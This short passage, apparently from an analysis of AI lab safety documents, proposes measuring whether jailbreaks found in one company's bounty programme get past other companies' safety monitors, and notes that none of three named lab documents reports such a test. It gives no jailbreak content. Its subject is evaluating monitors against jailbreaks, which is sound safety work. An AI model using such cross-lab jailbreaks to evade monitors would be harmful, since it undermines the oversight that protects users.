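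The labs could measure this by testing jailbreaks from one company's bounty programme against the other companies' monitors. None of the three documents (Anthropic's paper, Google's paper and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6) reports such a test.
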